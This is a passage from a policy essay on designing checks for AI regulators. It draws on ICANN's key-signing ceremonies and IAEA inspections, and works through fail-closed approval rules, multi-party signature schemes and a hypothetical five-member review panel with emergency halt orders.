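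Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling at all. They were spread across the world, which normally makes the key safer but now meant they couldn't gather for the ceremony. Without a ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. ICANN's board considered contingency plans on 16 April, according to its *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020). Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent their safe deposit box keys to staff, who stood in for them. Each key went to a different employee. The staff streamed the ceremony online and made enough signatures for nine months instead of three, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*.

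So the operator's employees briefly held access that the rules normally deny them. The change was made openly and was probably unavoidable. ICANN hoped to return to normal ceremonies in 2021, but they resumed only in 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). The current policy still allows extra signatures when a later ceremony is in doubt, but only if both PTI and Verisign consent and their executives approve.

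The scheme has weaknesses that an AI version would share. The operator keeps the list of officers, so it has some influence over who watches it. Both sites are in the United States. Foreign officers could refuse to take part in a signing, but they could not keep American officials out of the building. All the officers depend on the same hardware. According to Wessels and Arends, PTI created a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because support for the hardware had ended. A replacement key, made on another supplier's devices, came into use on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN said the change went as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems were affected.

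The officers also have a much easier task than an AI panel would. They watch a scripted procedure and confirm that the staff followed it. An AI panel would have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and honest members could disagree.

### Inspectors who cannot shut a plant

Another way to limit an overseer is to separate the people who inspect from the people who decide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, they must have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to a board of 35 countries. The board tells the country to correct the violation and informs the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The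 Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that all these steps are compulsory on paper.

If the country still doesn't comply, the board can suspend nuclear assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the agency can suspend the country's membership rights. The agency may also approve facility designs in advance for projects it supports. But Ansari points out that it works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely disable a plant. An inspector who invented a violation would therefore have to convince the Director General and then a board of governments before anything happened to the country.

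The separation also has a serious drawback, as the dispute with Iran illustrates. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the same month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Since then the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks. The board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding the breach, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The report brings no automatic sanctions, and Russia or China, which both voted against it, could veto new ones.

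In October the Director General again asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). On 19 November the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit the inspectors, but its objection has some basis, because one of the countries demanding inspections had bombed the sites.

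An AI inspectorate within one country would have more power than an international one, because a court can order a company to open its files and the police can enforce the order. Under an agreement between the United States and China, nobody could enforce such an order, so inspectors would depend on consent, as the IAEA does. Even within a country, an inspectorate that can only report needs a second body that will act on its reports. It also needs protection from that body, because a minister who controls the inspectors' budget can influence what they find.

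Inspectors should not be the only source of information. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims about AI. An employee who can report directly to a court or legislature gives the public some protection if inspectors ignore a problem.

### When the authority does not answer

A law also has to specify what happens when an authority doesn't respond. Suppose 100 applications go unanswered, and 2 percent of the models are dangerous. A fail-open rule, which treats silence as approval, would release two dangerous models, while a fail-closed rule, which treats silence as refusal, would needlessly delay 98 harmless ones. The fail-closed rule is better if one dangerous release does more than 49 times as much harm as one needless delay. If each needless delay costs $50 million, the break-even harm is $2.45 billion per dangerous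 model.

If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the break-even point rises to about $50 billion. Nobody knows the true proportion, so people who agree about the possible harms can reasonably disagree about which rule to use. A regulator could apply the fail-open rule to most models and the fail-closed rule to the few that have already failed a published test for a catastrophic ability. The office that sets the test would then gain power, because a stricter test would move more models into the fail-closed group.

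Each rule also gives someone a reason to keep the office from answering. If silence counts as approval, a reckless developer could flood the office with paperwork just before a deadline. A government that wants to hurt a company could understaff the office if silence counts as refusal. One remedy is to pass an unanswered application to a second office with its own budget and a short deadline, and to allow the release only if that office is silent too. If each office independently misses 10 percent of its deadlines, both will miss them for only 1 percent of applications. But the second office has to keep enough experts for work it will rarely do.

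Proposals for AI hardware have not settled this question. In one design, a large training run could start only after several parties approved it with cryptographic signatures. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and rates it as speculative, because nobody has a prototype or a plan for what happens if a signatory does not respond. The version by Sastry and colleagues requires every party's signature, which would prevent any one party from starting a run alone but would also let any one party block every run.

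### Open-source tools for checking

An overseer gains hidden power if no one else can run its test. With open-source testing software, a developer can run the same checks before it applies, and a university can repeat a disputed result. Outsiders can also look for rules that treat one company differently. The Clipper chip's cipher was classified, so outsiders couldn't examine it this way.

Publishing the code does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Hicks notes that open-source systems are not necessarily more secure than closed ones, because somebody still has to find the flaws and have the time and money to fix them. A testing law could fund this work, for instance by rewarding people who report errors.

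The overseer can publish the testing software but keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train their models for the test. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the questions without revealing them. If the developer disputes the result, a judge can privately compare the questions with the commitment and check whether the overseer wrote harder ones for this company. The public still has to trust the judge's decision about whether the questions were fair.

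### Several jurisdictions

Countries can divide power over AI by deciding separately or together whether to approve a model. If they decide separately, a developer refused approval in one country can still earn money elsewhere, which makes unfair refusals less effective. But the developer can also release a dangerous model from the country with the weakest rules, and if its weights are open, users everywhere can download them.

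If countries decide together, they need a voting threshold, but alliances can make that threshold misleading. Suppose any three of five governments can disable a class of chips. If three of them are close allies and vote as one, they can act without the other two and block anything those two want. Requiring at least one signature from each of two rival blocs would stop either bloc from acting alone, but it would also give each a veto. The UN Security Council has a version of this flaw, since it needs nine of 15 votes to act but any one of its five permanent members can block a decision.

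Ansari expects many countries to reject any system that lets others disable their chips, and has found no detailed design for sharing that power. Mutual inspection is more realistic. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical checks that are not ready. Foreign inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. The host country would give up some secrecy but keep control of its chips.

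### Reasons, deadlines, appeals and expiry dates

Ordinary legal procedure can make a veto harder to misuse. If an official has to publish the reasons for stopping a model, competitors, journalists and legislators can compare them with the reasons given in similar cases. Some details must stay secret, such as attack instructions that the model produced. A court can read those details in private, but the developer has trouble answering them unless a lawyer with security clearance sees them on its behalf.

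Publication has little effect if nobody has a duty to respond. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where the government replaced formal audits with a requirement to publish data. Accountability weakened because few citizens had the time or training to analyse the figures. For AI, published reasons should therefore come with a right to sue and a body that must review them.

Deadlines stop an official from winning by delay, but they also make an overworked office more likely to decide carelessly. Appeals correct some mistakes, but they require lawyers and time, which favours large developers. An appeal is also of little use if the developer can't examine the evidence. Hicks uses Horizon, an accounting system linked to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice, to illustrate how a system's operator can exploit its private knowledge of the system's errors. A developer that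 challenges a failed safety test should automatically get the record of the testing tool's known errors.

The protection an expiry date gives depends on who can renew the order. Under the American National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. When an American federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order generally expires after 14 days. The court can extend it once for good cause, but it normally has to hear both sides before keeping the restriction in place any longer.

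### One training run under a combined design

Nobody has built a system that combines these safeguards, but a hypothetical case can show how they would work together. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and files a notice with a national register, which must accept it. On 1 March the developer starts training on 16,000 rented chips. At the chip speed and price that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the run takes about 73 days and costs roughly $157 million.

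During training, the developer keeps its log on its own computers and publishes commitments to it every week in several public logs. The cloud provider's billing records confirm how many chips the developer is using. The register is a central system, but the public logs make it hard for its staff to alter the history unnoticed. Hicks recommends this kind of compromise, with a decentralised record on top of an efficient central system.

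In April a lottery assigns two auditors. They work at the developer's offices and take no copies of the weights. When the run ends on 13 May, they check random segments of the log, using zero-knowledge proofs where practical. Each auditor publishes an opinion, and neither can block the release.

Suppose a developer files a release notice on 20 May, which starts a 30-day review period. The head of government, the governing party, the opposition, the senior judges and the regional governments each appoint one member of a five-person panel. The panel can stop the release only if three members sign an order with published reasons. If the panel does nothing, the developer can release the model on 19 June.

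Suppose the head of government wants to hold the model back to gain an advantage in trade talks, and the member he appointed agrees. He still needs two of the other four. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, he succeeds about 5 percent of the time. But the governing party's member is probably less independent. If that member is certain to obey, the head of government needs only one of the remaining three, and his chance rises to 27 percent. The opposition, the judges and the regions therefore provide most of the protection.

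The developer pays for two audits and loses a month of sales even if nobody finds a problem. The risk to the public is that a dangerous model will be released if three members can't agree that it is dangerous. The law should exempt small training runs from these requirements.

### What stays central

The panel can't protect the developer from the chip companies Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, each of which could slow the developer's next run by delaying an order. Chip designers may also want checking features for their own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that these features could help companies enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who use cheap gaming chips for AI training. A law can forbid Nvidia to use safety data to choose its customers, but developers would still depend on Nvidia because an equivalent supplier can't be created quickly.

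The cloud provider can suspend the developer's account, a measure Ansari describes as routine and already widely used. If it did so mid-run, the developer would lose access to its chips without any decision by the panel. The developer could sign contracts with two providers, but training one model across both is harder, and keeping spare capacity is expensive. A statutory notice period, with an exception for emergency orders, would at least give the developer time to move its checkpoints.

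The legislature also keeps control, because it wrote the rule that three of five members must sign and can change it to one of five. It can also leave seats empty. If two of the five seats are vacant and the law still requires three signatures, every remaining member has a veto over a stop order. Fixed terms and a rule that members stay until their successors arrive would prevent this, but a legislative majority could repeal both. Putting these protections in a constitution could make them harder to repeal, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

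Finally, the panel offers no protection from officials who can still use export law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

### Stopping a dangerous model in time

The main objection is that all this may be too slow. Suppose that on 24 June, five days after the release, one of the auditors discovers that the model can help amateurs attack hospital computers. Every hour matters, and a panel with five appointing bodies seems unlikely to act that quickly.

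A panel that needs signatures from any three of its five members can be more dependable in an emergency than a single official. If each person has an 80 percent chance of being reachable within an hour, at least three of the five will be reachable 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the single official. Requiring all five to sign would work only 33 percent of the time. The panel could lose its advantage if the same cyberattack or holiday made several members unreachable at once.

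Agreement takes longer because members have to understand the evidence, so the law could let one official act first, provided the order ends unless somebody else confirms it. The director of the regulator would order a halt on the evening of 24 June, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless three panel members confirmed it. A confirmed order would last 30 days, with a court hearing within the first 14 days, and both the panel and the court would have to approve any extension.

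Suppose again that the director has a 10 percent chance of issuing a wrongful order and that the panel has its usual 0.86 percent chance of wrongly confirming it. The chance of a wrongful halt lasting more than three days is then 10 percent of 0.86 percent, or about 1 in 1,200. Wrongful halts of up to three days would remain fairly common. The developer would lose some sales and some of its customers' trust, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted six times as long. The law would also have to forbid a second halt on the same facts, or the director could issue a new one every three days.

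Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could extend a halt without a second body's agreement, though the developer could challenge it in court. The advantage is that the government would have 45 days to investigate before it needed a new order. Three days may be too short to establish what a model can do, so a cautious panel might let a justified order lapse. The panel could address this by setting a lower standard of proof for the first 30 days than for any extension.

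An emergency order, however many people sign it, doesn't work well once the public has downloaded a model's weights. Most of the protection for open-weight models therefore has to come from the panel's examination in the 30 days before release. A legislature could reasonably give the panel longer to examine these models, or let two members extend the wait by a week, even though this would make an unjustified delay easier to arrange.
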